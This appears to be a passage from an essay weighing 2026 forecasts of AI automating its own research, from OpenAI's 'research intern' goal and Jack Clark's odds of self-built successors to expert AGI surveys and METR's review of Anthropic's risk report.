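People who forecast a fast transition usually have the automation of AI research in mind. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, made a forecast about something more extreme in May 2026. He put the chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about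 60% by the end of 2028. After METR's report, thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI by itself, less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates might be wrong or that AI might meet a bottleneck.

thezvi quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for the work that Claude leads and got something close to full automation by the end of 2027. Two figures can't support much of a forecast, though. If Claude's share goes on rising by about four percentage points a month, as it did between February and August, it will reach 90% in December 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, it will get there in February 2027. And it may stop well short of 90% if the remaining work resembles the jobs at which OpenAI's agents still fail three times in four.

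The slow forecasts are mostly about a broader achievement than automating AI research. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To qualify, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research in 2028 and still fail that test for years, because it might be worse than a good judge or a good headteacher. Clark and the median expert could therefore both be right, though most of the experts would probably forecast earlier dates if AI did start to build its own successors.

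Neither group's forecast is about superintelligence itself. If the transition began with GPT-3.5 in 2022, it has already taken longer than hours or months. But if it begins at Bostrom's crossover, when machines start to do most of the work of improving themselves, there is nothing to measure yet, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI still direct the research. The measurements of 2026 support a gradual approach to the crossover and a slow spread of AI through the economy. They can't rule out a sudden change after the crossover, because the value of *a* might be different once AI no longer has to wait for people.

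Even if change is gradual, people may notice the important changes late. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. METR told the company that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as its early warning.
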